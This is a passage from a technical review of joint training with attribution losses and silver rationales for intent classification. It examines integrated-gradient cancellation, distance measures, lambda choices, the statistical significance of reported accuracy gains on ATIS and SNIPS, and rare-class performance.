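Integrated gradients adds up these gradients along the path and multiplies them by a distance that is the same for every class, so the attributions also sum to zero across classes. If "meal" has an attribution of 0.10 for the meal class, its attributions for all the other classes add up to −0.10. Each word's average attribution across classes is therefore zero. With two marked words, the attribution loss is always $(0-1)^2 + (0-1)^2 = 2$. No change to the parameters can lower it, so joint training is the same as ordinary training.

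Logits don't have to add up to anything, but they lead to a different problem. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients is linear, meaning that the attributions for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sum of their attributions. The averaged attributions therefore explain the mean of the logits:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} a_i^j = \text{IG}_i(\bar z), \qquad \bar z = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} z_j$$

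This mean does not affect the softmax probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. For example, logits of 5.0, 4.0 and 3.5 give the same probabilities as the earlier 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. A network could bring the attribution loss to zero by counting the marked words and adding the count to every logit, without changing any prediction. It would still have to recognise the main verb and its object, which might change its inner layers in useful ways, but the loss would not make the label depend on those words.

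Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya credit the averaging to Jayaram and Allaway, who trained a classifier to detect whether a comment is for or against something. Jayaram and Allaway do combine the classes, on the grounds that evidence against one class matters as much as evidence for another. But they square before summing:

$$a_i = \sqrt{\sum_{c}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial e_{ik}}\,e_{ik}\right)^2}$$

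Here $f_c$ is the output for class $c$ and $e_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding of word $i$. Squares are never negative, so the terms cannot cancel each other. Jayaram and Allaway also used this measure only to evaluate their classifier, which they trained with attention weights.

The code behind the intent experiments probably differs from the equation, but it is impossible to tell how from the published description. Agreement with the silver rationales rose in all ten comparisons based on integrated gradients, which would be surprising if the loss never changed. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya's equations also aren't an exact record, since their cross-entropy formula takes the logarithm of the label instead of the probability. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent the cancellation, but they don't say whether they did so.

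Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attributions have meaning only relative to assumptions such as the baseline and the path, and that studies should report these assumptions. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya report the number of points on the path but not the baseline, the output or the treatment of signs.

The simplest fix is to use only the attributions for the correct class, as in the meal example. Computing them from that class's probability avoids the cancellation. For problems with several classes, Sarpong and Commey use the correct class's logit. It still includes the part that all logits share, so some of the weakness remains. Subtracting the mean logit would remove this shared part.

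Adding up a separate squared loss for each class works only if the classes have different targets. With probabilities and the same target $t_i$ for every class, the cancellation returns in another form:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{C} (a_i^j - t_i)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{C} (a_i^j)^2 + C\,t_i^2$$

The last term is constant, so the loss would push the attributions of all words, marked and unmarked, towards zero. Separate losses also need more computation. A program can get the averaged attributions from the gradient of the mean output, which takes one gradient per point on the path. Separate attributions generally take one gradient per class at each point, or 21 for ATIS.

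### Other ways to score the words

Several scores take less computation than integrated gradients, including the plain input gradients that Ross and colleagues penalised. Another is gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the corresponding embedding. It needs only one backward pass and gives the same result as integrated gradients for a linear function with a zero baseline. It can give an important word a low score where the output is flat, although computing the gradient from logits avoids the flattening caused by softmax.

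Ferreira and colleagues scale these scores so that their squares add up to 1, then take absolute values. They keep a target of 1 for every marked word, so the targets still cannot all be met when several words are marked. With four marked words, for example, equal scores can be at most 0.5 each. The best achievable pattern still has zeros on all unmarked words, unlike the pattern that the squared loss favours for raw integrated gradients. Because of the absolute values, a marked word that strongly lowers the probability of the correct class gets the same credit as one that raises it.

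Attention weights take even less extra computation, because a transformer already computes them. Ferreira and colleagues use the top layer's weights for the token whose final representation determines the label. Jayaram and Allaway average the attention that each word receives over all layers, heads (parallel sets of attention weights) and tokens. Attention weights are never negative and are the same for every class, so they can show that the network uses "airlines", but not whether the word supports the airline class or counts against the meal class.

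Top-layer attention has another limitation. By the time information reaches the top layer, the position of one word may contain information from others. Attention rollout tries to account for this by combining the weights of all layers. In each layer it mixes the attention matrix $A$ with the identity matrix $I$, because a transformer also passes each token's representation on directly, and then multiplies the results:

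$$R = \tilde A^{L}\,\tilde A^{L-1}\cdots \tilde A^{1}, \qquad \tilde A^{l} = 0.5\,A^{l} + 0.5\,I$$

In the upper layer of a hypothetical two-layer transformer, the token that determines the label has an attention weight of 0.8 on the position of "meal" and 0.2 on that of "airlines". Top-layer attention uses these weights as the scores. In the lower layer, the position of "meal" has a weight of 0.1 on itself and 0.9 on "airlines", while the other two positions attend only to themselves. Rollout gives "meal" a score of 0.22 and "airlines" 0.28, because much of the information at the position of "meal" in the upper layer came from "airlines". This is why Ferreira and colleagues suspected that a network could satisfy a loss on top-layer attention without changing its decisions.

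More thorough attribution methods are hard to use in training. Ferreira and colleagues used two of them, ALTI and DecompX, only for analysis. On long texts, these methods took too long or ran out of memory, even when processing two texts at a time on a 40-gigabyte GPU.

Attribution methods differ in more than the compute they need. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So a network trained to match a rationale under one method may not match it under another.

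### Other ways to measure the distance

The loss also needs a measure of the distance between scores and targets. Suppose the scores for the meal request add up to 1, with 0.30 for "meal", 0.10 for "options", 0.40 for "airlines" and 0.025 for each of the other eight words. The targets are 0.5 for "meal" and "options" and 0 for the rest. Four common measures give these values, where $m$ is the highest score of any unmarked word:

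| Distance | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $\sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2$ | 0.365 |
| Absolute error | $\sum_i \lvert a_i - t_i \rvert$ | 1.20 |
| KL divergence | $\sum_i t_i \log(t_i / a_i)$ | 1.06 |
| Order loss | $\sum_{i\ \text{marked}} \min(a_i/m - 1,\ 0)^2$ | 0.625 |

Unlike squared error, absolute error doesn't give large misses extra weight. In the earlier example with four marked words and targets of 1, the absolute error is 3 for both the strange classifier, whose attributions are 0.73 on marked words and −0.27 elsewhere, and the one that depends equally on the four marked words. So absolute error favours neither pattern, whereas squared error pushed the network away from the sensible one.

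KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the scores must be positive and add up to 1. Unmarked words have a target of 0 and drop out of the formula, but they still affect the loss indirectly because any score they receive leaves less for the marked words. The penalty grows without limit as the score of a marked word approaches zero, which could be a problem when a silver rationale includes a word unrelated to the label.

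The order loss requires only that every marked word score higher than every unmarked one. In the example, it falls to zero once "meal" and "options" both score above 0.40. This avoids the problem of unreachable sums. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the order loss suits noisy rationales, because a wrongly marked word no longer has to score as high as possible. It handles omissions less well. If the rules mark "airport" but skip "aircraft", the loss still requires "airport" to rank above "aircraft".

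Joshi and colleagues compared these four measures and two others on sentiment analysis and on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Absolute error did best overall for sentiment analysis on unfamiliar datasets. With gradient times input as the attribution method, a classifier trained on film reviews reached 94.6% on Yelp reviews with absolute error, 92.2% with squared error and 92.1% with no attribution loss. For natural language inference, no measure stood out.

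These results are averages of three training runs and may be noisy. The Huber loss, another of their measures, equals half the squared error when scores lie between 0 and 1, as theirs did, so it should behave like squared error with a smaller lambda. Yet with scores from a separately learned extractor, Yelp accuracy was 89.9% with the Huber loss and 82.3% with squared error. Much of that gap is probably due to chance. Their formulas for KL divergence and binary cross-entropy are also identical when all targets are 0 or 1, but the results differ, so here too the code must have departed from the equations.

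### How large lambda should be

Published values of lambda range from 1 to a million:

| Study | Scores used in the loss | Lambda |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Avci | Raw integrated gradients, listed words only | 1,000,000 for identity terms; 100,000 for toxic words |
| Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya | Integrated gradients averaged over classes, all words | 1,000,000 on ATIS; 100,000 (CNN) and 10,000 (LSTM) on SNIPS |
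| Jayaram and Allaway | Mean attention, as shares of the total | 49,152 or 16,384 |
| Joshi and colleagues | Gradient times input, attention or a learned extractor, rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 1 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Top-layer attention, rollout or gradient times input, normalised | 1 |

These numbers are a poor measure of how strongly each loss affected training, because lambda multiplies quantities of very different sizes. Liu and Avci tried powers of ten and kept the value with the best F1 score on their development set. With a target of 0 and a lambda of a million, an attribution of 0.001 adds 1 to the loss, about as much as giving the correct class a probability of 0.37. Consistent with this, the average attributions of the five identity terms they report ended up within 0.001 of zero. Such a large lambda can work here because a network can always meet a target of 0 by ignoring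 the word.

Targets of 1 are harder to meet. In the meal example, a lambda of a million would turn the attribution loss of 1.83 into 1.83 million, against a cross-entropy of 1.46, and the label would have almost no direct influence on training. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya tried lambdas between 1 and 10 billion and kept those with the best results. They don't say which measure they used, or whether they took it from the development set or the test set. If their loss was constant, as the equation implies for probabilities, the search would have just repeated ordinary training and kept the run that happened to score best. They don't report lambda for BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2.

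Jayaram and Allaway explain their large lambda values by the small number of marked examples. Only 519 of their 13,438 training examples had rationales, and the rest contributed zero to the average attribution loss. The loss is also small because the shares of up to 250 tokens add up to 1, so each share is small and its squared error is even smaller. The test results for their ordinary classifier imply a loss of about 0.00005 per marked text. Averaged over the full training set and multiplied by a lambda of 49,152, this comes to roughly 0.1, so even the weighted loss was modest.

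Their evidence for choosing 49,152 is also weak. On the full dataset, the development score was 0.726 both with this value and with no attribution loss, while the next lower and higher values they tried gave 0.712 and 0.711. Each figure comes from a single run, so the peak may well be due to chance.

Joshi and colleagues fixed lambda at 1 in all their experiments, along with other settings that had made little difference in early tests or weren't the focus of the study. Rescaling the scores allowed them to use a small value. Ferreira and colleagues tried 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and picked the value with the lowest cross-entropy, which favours classification over agreement with the rationale. They then varied lambda from 0 to 100. As it increased, the attribution loss fell and the cross-entropy rose, but rollout needed a larger lambda than top-layer attention before its attribution loss fell much.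 In their main experiments, with lambda at 1, the attribution loss for attention fell to 0.040, close to the 0.030 they got by training on that loss alone. For rollout it fell only to 0.064, twice the attainable 0.032.

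## What joint training does to accuracy, and why pretrained transformers may gain less

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya compared ordinary and joint training for five models on ATIS and SNIPS. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were pretrained transformers, while the CNN and the LSTM had no comparable pretraining. Joint training came out ahead in all ten comparisons:

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary training | Joint training | Gain in points | Gain in test requests |
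|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | CNN | 82.32% | 86.24% | 3.92 | about 35 |
| ATIS | LSTM | 93.23% | 95.27% | 2.04 | about 18 |
| ATIS | GPT-2 | 88.51% | 91.63% | 3.12 | about 27 |
| ATIS | BERT | 97.2% | 97.6% | 0.4 | about 4 |
| ATIS | RoBERTa | 97.6% | 97.8% | 0.2 | about 2 |
| SNIPS | CNN | 97.14% | 97.17% | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| SNIPS | LSTM | 97.83% | 97.86% | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| SNIPS | GPT-2 | 98.44% | 98.47% | 0.03 | 0.2 |
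| SNIPS | BERT | 98.31% | 98.38% | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| SNIPS | RoBERTa | 98.51% | 98.57% | 0.06 | 0.4 |

The last column converts the published percentages using 700 test requests for SNIPS and 880 for ATIS. The ATIS figure is approximate because the researchers give 893 in one place, but their class-by-class results cover 876.

The paper's text reports a 3-4% improvement on ATIS for both the CNN and the LSTM, but the LSTM gained only 2 points. The text doesn't discuss GPT-2, which gained more than the LSTM.

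The CNN's 82% accuracy is only about ten points higher than a program would get by always answering "flight", because flight requests make up 72% of the ATIS test set. The classifier that gained the most was therefore also the weakest.

### Which gains could be chance

The two versions of a model classify the same test requests, so a fair comparison uses only the requests that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If joint training made no difference, each of these requests would be equally likely to favour either version.

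BERT's gain is about four requests. The most favourable possibility is that joint training corrected four errors and introduced none. The chance of four tosses all landing the same way is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

Researchers usually want this number, the p-value, to be below 0.05, which would take at least six corrections even with no new errors. If joint training corrected ten errors and introduced six, the net gain would still be four, but the p-value would be about 0.45. For RoBERTa's two requests, the p-value is at least 0.5.

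The evidence for the larger gains is stronger. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya don't report how many errors joint training corrected and how many it introduced, but the p-values would be highest if the two versions of each model had no errors in common. The jointly trained CNN would then have corrected about 156 errors and made 121 new ones, for a p-value of about 0.04. The p-value would be about 0.05 for GPT-2 and 0.09 for the LSTM. Two versions of a classifier tend to fail on many of the same requests, so the actual p-values are probably lower. If the ordinary LSTM also made half of the jointly trained LSTM's errors, the LSTM's p-value would be about 0.03.

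These tests compare only two particular trained networks. Retraining a network from a different random starting point usually changes its accuracy slightly, and the researchers report neither repeated runs nor any measure of this variation. Their class-by-class results for BERT fine-tuned on ATIS add up to at most 847 correct answers out of 876, or 96.7%, while their main results give 97.2% for ordinary training. The two figures probably come from different runs, so retraining alone may have changed accuracy by about half a point, slightly more than BERT gained from joint training.

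On SNIPS, one request out of 700 changes accuracy by 0.14 points, so a single pair of runs can't differ by 0.03 or 0.07 points. Only three of the ten accuracies (97.14%, 97.86% and 98.57%) correspond to a whole number of correct answers. The others could be averages over several runs, but the researchers don't mention averaging. Either way, joint training had no practical effect on SNIPS accuracy.

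The search for lambda may also have favoured joint training, because Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya tried many values and kept the best. Suppose they tried the 11 powers of ten from 1 to 10 billion and picked the winner on the test set, which their description doesn't rule out. Even if the attribution loss did nothing, the best of 11 runs would on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical run. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, joint training would appear to gain about 0.5 points, more than BERT's actual gain. Keeping the best of many values also makes ten gains out of ten weaker evidence that joint training helps.

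The same process would need a standard deviation of about 2.5 points to produce the CNN's gain, which seems too large. So the gains of the CNN and GPT-2 on ATIS are probably real, at least under these training settings, and the LSTM's may well be too. The gains of BERT and RoBERTa are too small to distinguish from zero.

### Strong priors or little room for improvement

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya believe that BERT and RoBERTa gained less because of the "strong priors" they acquired in pretraining. This is reasonable, since a model that has already learned from general text how "meal" relates to "dinner" may have less to learn from a rationale that marks "meal".

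But pretraining alone can't explain the pattern. GPT-2 is also pretrained, and it gained 3.1 points, more than the LSTM, which was not pretrained.

A simpler explanation is that BERT and RoBERTa had few errors left to correct. A classifier with 97.6% accuracy can't gain 3 points, whatever the loss. It makes more sense to compare the share of errors that joint training removed on ATIS:

| Model | Errors with ordinary training | Errors with joint training | Share of errors removed |
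|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 17.68% | 13.76% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 11.49% | 8.37% | 27% |
| LSTM | 6.77% | 4.73% | 30% |
| BERT | 2.8% | 2.4% | 14% |
| RoBERTa | 2.4% | 2.2% | 8% |

The shares for BERT and RoBERTa are still lower, but they are based on very few requests. If joint training had removed 25% of each model's errors, the gain would have been about six requests instead of four for BERT, and about five instead of two for RoBERTa. A difference of two or three requests is much too small to show that these models respond differently. The last few errors may also be harder to remove, since some requests are ambiguous or have doubtful labels.

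Joint training raised the CNN's accuracy on SNIPS by only 0.03 points, from 97.14% with ordinary training. That starting accuracy is almost exactly BERT's on ATIS, so if joint training helped because a model lacked pretraining, the CNN should have gained more than BERT. However, the datasets differ, and SNIPS has nearly 1,900 training requests per intent, which may be enough for a CNN to learn the relevant words without rationales. This suggests a broader version of the researchers' explanation, in which pretraining and plentiful data both reduce how much a model can still learn from rationales.

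On ATIS, the lower a model's accuracy with ordinary training, the more it gained from joint training. Weaker models may gain more because they have more room to improve, but chance can produce the same pattern. A network that does badly in its only ordinary run through bad luck will usually do better when retrained with any loss. This may have happened with GPT-2, which scored almost five points below the LSTM on ATIS but beat both the LSTM and BERT on SNIPS. GPT-2 may also not have finished learning ATIS, since two passes through the data in batches of 32 requests take only about 280 training steps, compared with about 820 for SNIPS. In that case, joint training improved an undertrained model.

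Studies of attention losses show that pretrained transformers can differ a lot from one another. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested four of them, each with between 110 and 160 million parameters, using three training runs per setting. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful, offensive and normal posts, the F1 scores with ordinary training and the relative gains from the attention loss were:

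| Model | F1 with ordinary training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.499 | 22% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.542 | 2% |
| Pythia | 0.582 | 7% |
| BERT | 0.660 | 1% |

The weakest model gained the most and the strongest gained the least, although GPT-Neo does not fit this pattern. Even after a large gain, ModernBERT reached only about 0.61, below BERT with ordinary training. ModernBERT is newer than BERT, and some of its runs used a tenth of the study's standard learning rate, so its poor result with ordinary training could be another case of undertraining.

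Models with room to improve did not always gain from the attention loss either. GPT-Neo's F1 was only 0.352 at detecting whether a sentence contained an adjective phrase, and the attention loss lowered it by 1%. On a natural language inference dataset with about 549,000 training examples, none of the four models improved by even 1%, although GPT-Neo started at 0.706. Overall, the attention loss helped BERT and GPT-Neo on 6 of 14 tasks each, Pythia on 7 and ModernBERT on 8.

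Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT and DeBERTa, a later transformer, on the same 200 film reviews. BERT's F1 was 0.48 with ordinary training, and four of five attention losses based on human rationales raised it to between 0.58 and 0.78. DeBERTa started at 0.95, and none of the five losses improved it. Both models are pretrained, so the starting level explains this contrast better than pretraining does. Similarly, RoBERTa gains more from rationales when trained on five examples per class than on a full training set.

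These results don't rule out strong priors as an explanation. DeBERTa presumably started at 0.95 because it had learned more from pretraining, which may have left little room for improvement. But there is no support for the stronger claim that pretraining makes a model less responsive to rationales at equal accuracy.

### Training time, lambda and the number of layers

Short fine-tuning might also limit the gains. BERT and RoBERTa made only two passes through the training data, fewer than the LSTM and the CNN. Liu and Avci observed that joint training reaches its best performance later than ordinary training. When they trained a finished CNN for two more passes with the attribution loss, its F1 fell from 0.728 to 0.720, while joint training from the start reached 0.752. The two extra passes changed how the network treated identity terms but didn't improve its overall classification. However,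 GPT-2 gained 3 points on ATIS with the same two passes as BERT, so short training can't be the whole explanation.

A second possibility is that lambda was poorly chosen for the transformers. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya don't report the values they used, but their explanation scores suggest that BERT's was large enough to make joint training differ from ordinary training. On ATIS, agreement with the silver rationales, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.029 to 0.033 for all five models. The loss therefore seems to have affected the attributions of BERT and RoBERTa about as much as those of the CNN. A different lambda might still have balanced the two losses better.

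The difference in size between the two models may explain why similar changes in attributions came with such different changes in accuracy. BERT has 12 layers of attention and over 100 million parameters, while the CNN has a single layer of filters followed by the output. A larger network has more ways to lower an attribution loss without altering the features that decide the label. For instance, it could adjust its gradients along the path from the baseline without changing its predictions on real requests.

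GPT-2 is also a problem for this explanation, because its standard version has 12 layers too. It shares pretraining, depth and training time with BERT and RoBERTa, and differs from them most clearly in its low starting accuracy. It also reads text only from left to right, which could matter if a word early in a request has to be interpreted in light of a later one. With only one model of this type and no repeated runs, the effects of these two differences can't be separated.

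### An unpretrained network with plenty of data

Liu and Avci provide a useful older comparison because their CNN had no pretraining but 95,692 training comments. For the experiment with a target of 0 for identity terms, they averaged the results of five runs on the full dataset:

| Training method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.955 | 0.728 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | 0.957 | 0.739 |
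| Joint training | 0.958 | 0.752 |

The F1 score, which accounts for both missed toxic comments and false alarms, is more informative here than accuracy. Fewer than 10% of the training comments are toxic, so a classifier that always answered "harmless" would be about 90% accurate.

Joint training removed about 7% of the errors, close to RoBERTa's 8% on ATIS and far below the 22% for Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya's CNN. So the gain in accuracy can be small even without pretraining, when the network has enough data and already performs well. The comparison between the two CNNs is only rough, because one was trained to ignore words such as "gay" and the other to rely on words such as "meal".

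With 31,866 test comments, a gain of 0.3 points is about 96 comments, many more than the four requests behind BERT's result. The variation between the five runs is harder to judge, because Liu and Avci give only a maximum variance of 0.012 across all their measures. Taken literally, this is a standard deviation of about 0.11, large enough that the F1 gain of 0.024 could be noise. If they meant a standard deviation of 0.012, the gain would be about three times its standard error and fairly convincing.

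Even if the gain is real, it may not have come from better treatment of identity terms. On comments containing these terms, joint training raised F1 only from 0.692 to 0.697, while simply giving such comments extra weight raised it to 0.704. Most of the improvement must have come from the other comments. The attribution loss applies only to comments that contain a listed term, so it could affect the others only through the model's shared parameters. Liu and Avci suggest that joint training makes the classifier more robust in general. It may also have reduced overfitting, the tendency to learn accidental details of the training texts. In that case, a less meaningful penalty might have helped too.

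### Results from larger models

Recent studies don't show that rationales reliably raise accuracy in stronger models. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* reviews earlier work and cites accuracy gains of 0.4% to 3% on three tasks, as well as studies that found no improvement. It also cites a 2024 study in which Xie and colleagues applied attention losses to Llama-2-7b. They aimed to improve explanations, so the study doesn't show whether these losses raise accuracy.

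Much of the work on larger models uses written rationales instead of marked words. The model learns to write a sentence or paragraph justifying the label, and is penalised for differences from a reference text. This approach has no attribution loss, but it addresses a similar question of whether training with reasons improves on training with labels alone. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports higher accuracy from this approach for a seven-billion-parameter model on six conversational datasets. Other language models generated its explanations, so they are the written counterpart of silver rationales.

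How a model is trained on rationales seems to matter a lot. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), only one method of training on rationales consistently beat training on labels alone. It calculated separate losses for the label and the rationale, so that learning to write a long explanation didn't interfere with learning the label. Joint training also uses separate losses, but the attribution loss could still interfere with learning the label if lambda is too large.

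Task difficulty also matters. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that written rationales sometimes lowered performance and helped less on easier tasks. The second finding agrees with the small gains on SNIPS, where every model was already above 97%. The support is only indirect, because learning to write an explanation is very different from learning to match an attribution.

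### How to separate the explanations

The most direct test would use two copies of BERT with the same layers, one pretrained and one randomly initialized. Researchers could train both on subsets of different sizes, with and without the attribution loss, and plot the accuracy gained from the loss against the accuracy without it. If pretraining makes a model less responsive to rationales, the pretrained copy should gain less than the random copy at the same accuracy without the loss. If only room for improvement matters, the two curves should coincide. The random copy would need more data to reach a given accuracy, so the experiment should also compare the copies at equal training size.

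Testing the other explanations requires more conditions. Training for 2, 5 and 10 passes would show whether BERT needs more time to benefit from the attribution loss, and whether GPT-2's gain disappears once the model trained without that loss has converged. Repeating the test with only the first four of BERT's 12 layers would show whether depth matters. Lambda should be chosen on the development set, and ordinary training should get as many tuning attempts as joint training, so that neither benefits from a longer search.

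Each condition also needs several runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 points, about nine runs per method would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, five passes through about 4,000 training sentences took 3 to 4 minutes for models of this size. Even if the attribution loss made training 30 times slower, as it did for Liu and Avci, a joint run would take about two hours, and nine would take less than a day on one graphics card.

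More runs wouldn't fix the small test set, however. On ATIS, a gain of 0.4 points is about four requests, so a few unusual or mislabelled ones could decide the result. Repeating the comparison on a larger intent dataset, with several thousand test requests and a starting accuracy well below 97%, would better show whether BERT benefits from silver rationales.

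## Rare classes, few examples and easily confused classes

BERT's gain of about four requests on ATIS would matter much more if all four were meal requests. Overall accuracy can't show which classes improved, because it counts every request equally and 72% of the test requests are about flights. Macro-F1 is more suitable because it averages the F1 scores of the classes, so the six meal requests count as much as the 632 flight requests. A class's F1 score combines recall, the share of its requests that the classifier finds, with precision, the share of the classifier's answers for that class that are right. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), a study of Chinese academic texts, describes accuracy as reflecting how often a classifier is right on the data as they come, and macro-F1 as reflecting how evenly it treats the classes.

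### Why a rationale might help when examples are few

With little data, a classifier has trouble distinguishing informative words from coincidences. Suppose "Boston" occurs in 20% of all requests, whatever their intent. The chance that it occurs in at least three of the six meal requests used for training is about 10%. For ten equally common, independent words, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%. A network trained on six meal requests will therefore probably find some irrelevant word that looks like evidence for the class. With 600 meal requests, this would almost never happen. A rationale that marks "meal" in each of the six requests gives the network information it would otherwise need many more examples to learn.

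Melamud, Bornea and Barker (2019), in *Combining Unsupervised Pre-training and Annotator Rationales to Improve Low-shot Text Classification*, tested this on film reviews with human rationales. They had BERT predict the marked words as well as the label, and gave more weight to sentences in which it expected marked words. This is not an attribution loss, but the purpose is similar. They averaged 30 runs for each training size:

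| Training reviews | BERT without rationales | BERT with rationales |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58.5% | 58.4% |
| 60 | 70.7% | 81.6% |
| 200 | 83.8% | 90.9% |
| 400 | 86.2% | 92.2% |

The rationales helped BERT most at 60 reviews and not at all at 20, where it was barely better than guessing. At 20 reviews, they did improve a much simpler classifier, which compared averaged word embeddings, from 62.5% to 75.9%. So a large network may need a few dozen examples before it can use rationales.

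Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021), in *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, found much smaller gains from rationales. They also trained BERT to predict the label and the marked words together, on five datasets. With 100 examples per class, rationales raised the average F1 from 61 to 62, and with all the training data they raised it from 77 to 79. On film reviews with 200 training examples, the score was 82 with or without rationales, whereas Melamud and colleagues gained seven points at that size. One possible reason is that Bhat and colleagues started from a BERT model with extra pretraining on film reviews, which may already have taught it which words express praise or complaint. Another is that they didn't use the predicted rationales to weight sentences.

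A rationale can also help a classifier rule out more irrelevant words in a film review than in a chatbot request. The reviews that Melamud and colleagues used averaged 737 words, of which people had marked about 62 as the rationale. An ATIS request has about 11 words.

### The claim about meal, ground-fare and flight-number requests

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya report that joint training improves predictions for classes with few training samples, such as meal, ground fare and flight number. They publish class-by-class results for only one model, described as BERT fine-tuned on ATIS. They cite these results as evidence that ordinary models do badly on rare classes, so the model was almost certainly trained without the attribution loss. Without matching results for joint training, readers can't check that the improvement occurred or tell how large it was.

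The one published set of results does show where BERT fails. The numbers of correct answers below follow from the published recalls:

| Class | Test requests | Correct | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Aircraft | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Flight number | 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Ground fare | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| City | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Meal | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
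| Quantity | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Flight time | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Capacity | 21 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Five classes with 18 to 48 requests | 173 | 173 | 1.00 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| Flight | 632 | 623 to 628 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Rare classes are a clear weakness even for a pretrained transformer. BERT's published accuracy on ATIS is 97.2%, but macro-F1 over the 15 classes is about 0.78. The eight classes with ten or fewer test requests contain 50 requests, about 6% of the test set, but account for 15 of the 29 to 34 errors. The capacity class accounts for another ten.

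Networks without pretraining can do worse. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a small recurrent network similar to an LSTM had an F1 of 0.97 on flight requests and 0.00 on meal requests. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya's CNN and LSTM may have failed in the same way. If so, they had more to gain from the rationales than BERT did, but the researchers don't report results by class for either network.

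The classes are so small that even a complete comparison would be hard to interpret. BERT correctly classified two of the six meal requests. Treating these six as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of roughly 4% to 78%. One more correct answer would raise recall by 17 points and macro-F1 by about 0.01, but overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The three classes named in the claim have 21 test requests in total, and BERT classified nine of them correctly without joint training. Joint training raised its number of correct requests by about four across all classes. If all four were in these three classes, their combined recall would have risen from 43% to 62%. That would be a useful improvement, but the gain could equally have come from capacity or flight requests. The CNN classified about 35 more requests correctly with joint training, so at least 14 of those must have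 come from other classes.

BERT misclassified the Charlotte airport question as an airport request. In the published run, it missed only one of the nine aircraft requests, and its precision on the airport class implies exactly one false positive. The Charlotte question may well be that error, and joint training may have corrected it, but it is only one request.

The precisions may be slightly too low, though. When every request belongs to a listed class, each miss in one class is a false alarm in another, so the totals should match. The recalls imply at most 34 misses, but the precisions imply more than 40 false alarms. The researchers describe a test set of 893 requests, while their class-by-class results cover 876, and the 17 extra requests are a likely cause of the mismatch. The researchers say they removed requests with two intents and requests whose intent never occurs in training. If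 some of these stayed in the evaluation, they would add false alarms without adding misses. For example, a request labelled as both flight and airfare could count as one of airfare's 14 false alarms. The true macro-F1 may therefore be slightly above 0.78.

### What would test the claim

A proper test would first need the number of correct answers in each class for both versions of each model. *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* (Henning, Beluch and colleagues, 2022) recommends that NLP researchers always report results by class, since averages make it hard to see which classes improved.

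It would also need repeated runs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa five times per task, changing only the random seed. On film-review sentences, the model's average accuracy was 95.7%, close to BERT's on ATIS, and two runs gave different answers for about 1.9% of the sentences. At that rate, two ordinary runs on ATIS would differ on about 17 requests. Many of these would probably be in the rare classes, where BERT makes half its errors, so a change from two to four correct meal requests could easily happen between two runs of the same method.

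Pooling the rare classes would reduce the noise further. *Handling Class Imbalance in Low-Resource Dialogue Systems* (2020) scores dialogue classes in five groups by frequency, and image recognition studies often group classes by whether they have many, a medium number or few examples. The eight rare ATIS classes have a pooled recall of 35 out of 50, or 70%, with a confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. Joint training would have to correct at least six of the 15 misses and introduce no new ones, raising pooled recall to 82%, for the difference between two trained models to reach the usual significance threshold. Detecting a smaller improvement would need a larger test set.

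Finally, joint training should compete with the standard remedies for unbalanced classes. The simplest is to weight the cross-entropy loss by class:

$$L = -\sum_c w_c\, y_c \log p_c$$

The weight $w_c$ is often the inverse of the class's frequency. One meal request would then count as much as 611 flight requests. Another method is to repeat the rare examples during training. Henning and colleagues found that such methods generally bring small to moderate gains, while reported gains from generating more rare examples tend to be larger. They also advise researchers to compare a new method with methods of other types, which Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya did not do. Another remedy, training on pairs of examples, nearly doubled BERT's F1 on the rarest fifth of the classes in the dialogue study.

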